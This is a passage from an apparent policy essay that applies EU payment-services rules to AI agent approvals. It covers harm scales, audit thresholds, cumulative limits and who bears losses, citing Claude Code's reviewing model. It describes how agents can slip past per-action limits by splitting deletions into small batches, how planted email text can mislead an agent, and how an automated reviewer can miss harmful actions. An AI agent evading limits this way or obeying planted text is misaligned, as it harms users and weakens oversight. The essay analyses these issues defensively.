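| Reporting duty | PSP to its supervisor, with a yearly audit | Developer to customers or a regulator, with an outside audit |
| Threshold that withdraws the freedom | Two quarters in a row above the limit | A much shorter period, with a fresh start for each new model |

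Anthropic has used a scale of harm from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Such a scale can rank harms, but its scores can't be added up. Ten harms of severity 1 don't make one of severity 10, whereas ten thefts of €100 do equal one of €1,000 in fraud statistics.

Bad agent actions are also harder to count than bad payments. A payer can find a wrong payment on her statement, but a user may never learn that her agent sent a file to the wrong person. The developer would therefore have to examine a random sample of actions as well as count complaints. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. But a model graded the sessions, and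 Anthropic looked only at those its safety software had already flagged, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

An auditor also needs records. The European Commission requires PSPs to keep time-stamped logs from which they can reconstruct every event in a payment. Such logs matter most for agent actions that skip approval, since those leave no signature. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that accompanies an agent and lists the actions it may take, may not take, and must refer to a person. The file also specifies what evidence to record and which results trigger an audit. It must include at least one critical threshold, but whoever writes the file chooses the value.

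Two quarters would be too long to wait before withdrawing an agent's freedom to act without asking, because a developer can replace the model overnight and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one. Claude Code reacts much faster, going back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But this count leaves out actions that the reviewing model should have blocked but didn't, so a reviewing model that never blocked anything would never trigger the return to manual approval.

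### Harms that are hard to compare or too rare to measure

The lack of a common unit is a serious objection to any such threshold. Developers could set a separate limit for each type of action, much as payment law sets separate fraud rates for cards and transfers, but the harm would still vary within each type. An email to the wrong person might contain a lunch invitation or a list of patients. Somebody would also have to decide how many misdirected emails are tolerable.

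Separate limits also need more data. If a developer observes n actions and none are bad, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad actions is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one deletion in 10,000 goes wrong, it needs about 30,000 deletions without a mistake. A developer with many customers may collect these quickly, but a small firm that runs its own agent may not.

Averages work worst for rare, very large losses. Suppose an agent service performs a million actions a quarter, and each has a one in two million chance of causing a €5 million loss. The expected loss is €2.5 million a quarter. Yet the chance of a quarter without any loss is

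e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

so in most quarters the measured rate is zero and the service keeps its freedom.

Under payment law, a PSP can't use the low-risk exemption for a payment above €500, however little fraud it has. The equivalent rule for an agent is to ask before any very large or irreversible action, however good the agent's record. Anthropic goes further for some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the user's systems. Its reviewing model is designed never to approve these, so the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself.

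### Many small actions instead of one large one

An agent can bypass a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If it has to ask before it deletes more than 50 files, it can delete 2,000 files in 200 batches of ten without asking. It may do this without intending to avoid the limit, since agents often work in small steps anyway.

The low-value exemption for payments prevents this with a cumulative limit, and an agent's gateway could do the same. Let S be the number of files deleted since the last approval, a the number in the next batch, and L the limit. The gateway asks if

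S + a > L

With L = 50, five batches go through and the sixth needs approval. The payment rule counts only earlier payments, so the total can exceed the limit. Including a in the sum prevents this.

But if each approval sets S back to zero, the user gets 33 requests before the total reaches 2,000 files, and each request shows only ten. Someone who approves by habit will let them all through. Each request should therefore show the running total, and the agent should also have a daily maximum that approvals don't reset.

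Under the Council of the European Union's April 2026 text of the coming Payment Services Regulation, a customer who raises her spending limit remotely normally has to wait four hours before the increase takes effect. She can opt out of the delay, but the opt-out is subject to the same wait. A similar rule would give an agent's owner time to notice that somebody had tricked her into raising the agent's limits.

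Cumulative limits work for anything a gateway can count, such as euros, files or recipients. They can still miss harm in several ways:

- An agent can delete 40 files, overwrite 40 with blanks and move 40 to a folder that empties itself. Separate counters for each tool would miss the total, so the gateway has to count by effect.
- Payment law gives each card its own low-value allowance. If each copy of an agent had its own, ten copies could delete ten times as much. The limit should belong to the user or the data.
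- Quantity is a poor guide to the harm from leaked information. One password can matter more than a thousand photographs, and several harmless messages can reveal a secret together.
- Opening an account for a contractor and later giving all contractors access to the payroll may each be reasonable, but together they let a stranger in.

The reviewing model in Claude Code partly addresses the last problem, because it treats a chain of commands as one action and evaluates a script by what it would do. Its evaluation can be wrong, whereas a counter gives a firm guarantee, but only about the few things it counts.

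### What a signed approval should prove

If a user approved an action that went wrong, the developer will point to her approval. PSD2 limits how far a payment service provider can rely on the same argument. Under Article 72 (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), a correct record of the payment doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised it or was grossly negligent. A provider that alleges fraud or gross negligence must provide supporting evidence.

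The record still counts as evidence. A court might find it convincing if, for example, the payer had bought from the same shop every month.

The Council of the European Union's text is stricter. PSD2 requires the payment service provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, but under the Council's text the provider will have to prove that the payer *authorised* it, and strong customer authentication won't necessarily be enough. The provider must ask the payer what happened before deciding against her, and it can't treat her silence alone as proof.

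The case for a similar rule on agent approvals runs as follows:

1. A signature shows that the user's device approved one exact action.
2. It doesn't show what she understood, and many people approve requests without checking them.
3. The developer usually holds the other evidence, such as the conversation, the content of the screen and the time she took to respond.
4. The developer should therefore have to produce that evidence before it can hold her to the approval.

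The main objection is that users could disown choices they regret. Suppose an agent proposes a non-refundable flight for €400 and the user approves. If her approval never bound her, she could keep the ticket if the price then rose, but claim she never read the screen if it fell to €250, leaving the developer to bear the loss.

One answer is to treat the approval as proof of consent only to what the screen stated clearly. The user is then bound by a €400 price she didn't bother to read, but not by a no-refund condition the screen left out.

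This works for a price but less well for a computer command. The dangerous command was on the testers' screens too, and 86% of them approved it. It is hard to call a user grossly negligent for missing something most people miss, and perhaps the developer should have explained it better.

### Who pays for a misleading description

Suppose the owner of the joinery approves a request to "delete duplicate drawings", but the files include the only drawings of a kitchen, which cost €4,000 to redo. She relied on a description that the developer had let the agent write, although the gateway could have produced one from the stored call. The developer can also fix this for all its customers, which she can't. So there is a good case for making the developer pay.

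Even if the developer wasn't at fault, for instance because text planted in a supplier's email misled the agent, the user is no more to blame for that email and has even less control over how the agent reads it.

A stronger objection is that the loss has no natural ceiling. A payer can't directly lose more than the amount of the payment, but a firm paying €20 a month for an agent could lose a €400,000 contract if the agent deletes its drawings. The developer would have to charge far more or cap its liability. A cap at a year's fees would give the owner only €240 of her €4,000. Limits on the agent, such as letting it delete only 50 files a day, make the developer's risk easier to estimate and insure.

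Payment law has a simpler rule for cases where nobody asked the user at all. Under the Council's text, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if either payment service provider (PSP) applied an exemption from strong customer authentication. If the payee's PSP applied it, that PSP must compensate the payer's PSP. Applied to agents, this rule would make a developer that lets an action skip approval bear the loss if the user didn't want the action.

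On its own, this rule would encourage developers to ask about everything, because each click would shift the risk to the user. People would again get so many requests that they approve them by habit. The rule therefore needs to be paired with one like Article 72, so that a click alone isn't enough to shift the loss.

Users also switch requests off themselves. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 48% of active users of the command-line version have a rule that in practice lets the agent run almost any command. It is fairer for these users to bear the loss if they knew what they were allowing, but many may not have known. A rule that allows one programming language looks narrow, even though a program in that language can do nearly anything.

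### Proposals for agents that pay

Lawyers have begun to suggest how to divide losses when an agent makes a mistake with a payment. Freshfields thinks regulators might follow the British rules for refunding deceived payers, under which the payer's PSP and the recipient's PSP share the cost. The firm warns that this could be expensive for PSPs because agents can approve many payments quickly, and suggests that PSPs agree to share the risk with developers. Prepaid wallets would limit the loss in advance.

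| Proposal | Who pays the user | Who else contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on the British model | Her PSP | The payee's PSP, half | The developer pays nothing |
| Contract between PSP and developer | Her PSP, if it owes her a refund | The developer, as agreed | Gives her no new right |
| Prepaid wallet | Nobody, unless other rules apply | Nobody | She can lose the whole balance |
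| Whoever skips approval pays | The firm that skipped it | Depends on contracts | Firms may ask too often |

The British model is poorly suited to agents' mistakes. A payee's PSP can look for accounts that receive stolen money, but it can do little about an agent that orders trail shoes instead of running shoes from an honest shop. If that PSP still has to pay half the loss, the developer has less reason to improve the agent. A contract between a PSP and the developer shifts some of the loss to the developer, who can change the software, although a small developer may be unable to pay.

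Ashurst also wants contracts to settle liability and expects more refund claims and chargebacks (card payments that the issuer reverses after a complaint) in the meantime. The coming regulation, which treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiates or changes it without the user's consent, may not settle the matter. An agent that exceeds a €100 limit has the user's consent to shop but not to make that payment, and it is unclear whether the agent counts as a third party.
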